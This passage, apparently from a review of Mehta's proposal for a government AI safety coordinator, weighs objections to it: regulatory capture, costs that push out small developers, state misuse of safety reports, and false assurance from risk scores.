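Another objection is that the coordinator could end up serving the laboratories it is supposed to oversee. Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join a laboratory, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical staff to check companies' claims. But the proposal also invites developers to help set the thresholds, which gives them a direct way to weaken the rules. High compliance costs could also drive out small developers, leaving deployers with fewer models to choose from and increasing their shared dependence. Mehta favours lighter requirements for small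 developers, which would reduce that danger.

A government could also abuse the system by using safety reports to spy on laboratories, force them to help its intelligence services, or punish companies it disliked. Mehta would restrict the use of the data by law, keep model weights and users' data out of the reports, allow appeals to the courts, and require the legislature to renew the system periodically. Mehta accepts that these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. If a voluntary pilot began before any such law existed, the first laboratories to join would have to trust the government. Periodic renewal also has a drawback, because legislators may be most tempted to let the system lapse after several quiet years.

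The scores and tiers could also give false assurance by making AI look well supervised when nobody knows what the numbers mean. Mehta raises this objection and replies that pilot exercises would correct the measures or show that they don't work. Exercises can show how long a working group takes to act, but they are unlikely to show whether a system with twice the compute-at-risk would do twice the harm. Value at risk gave bank supervisors similar false assurance before 2008. Without evidence that the scores predict harm, a coordinator could reasonably use them to choose which systems to inspect first, but a low score would be a poor reason to skip inspecting a system.
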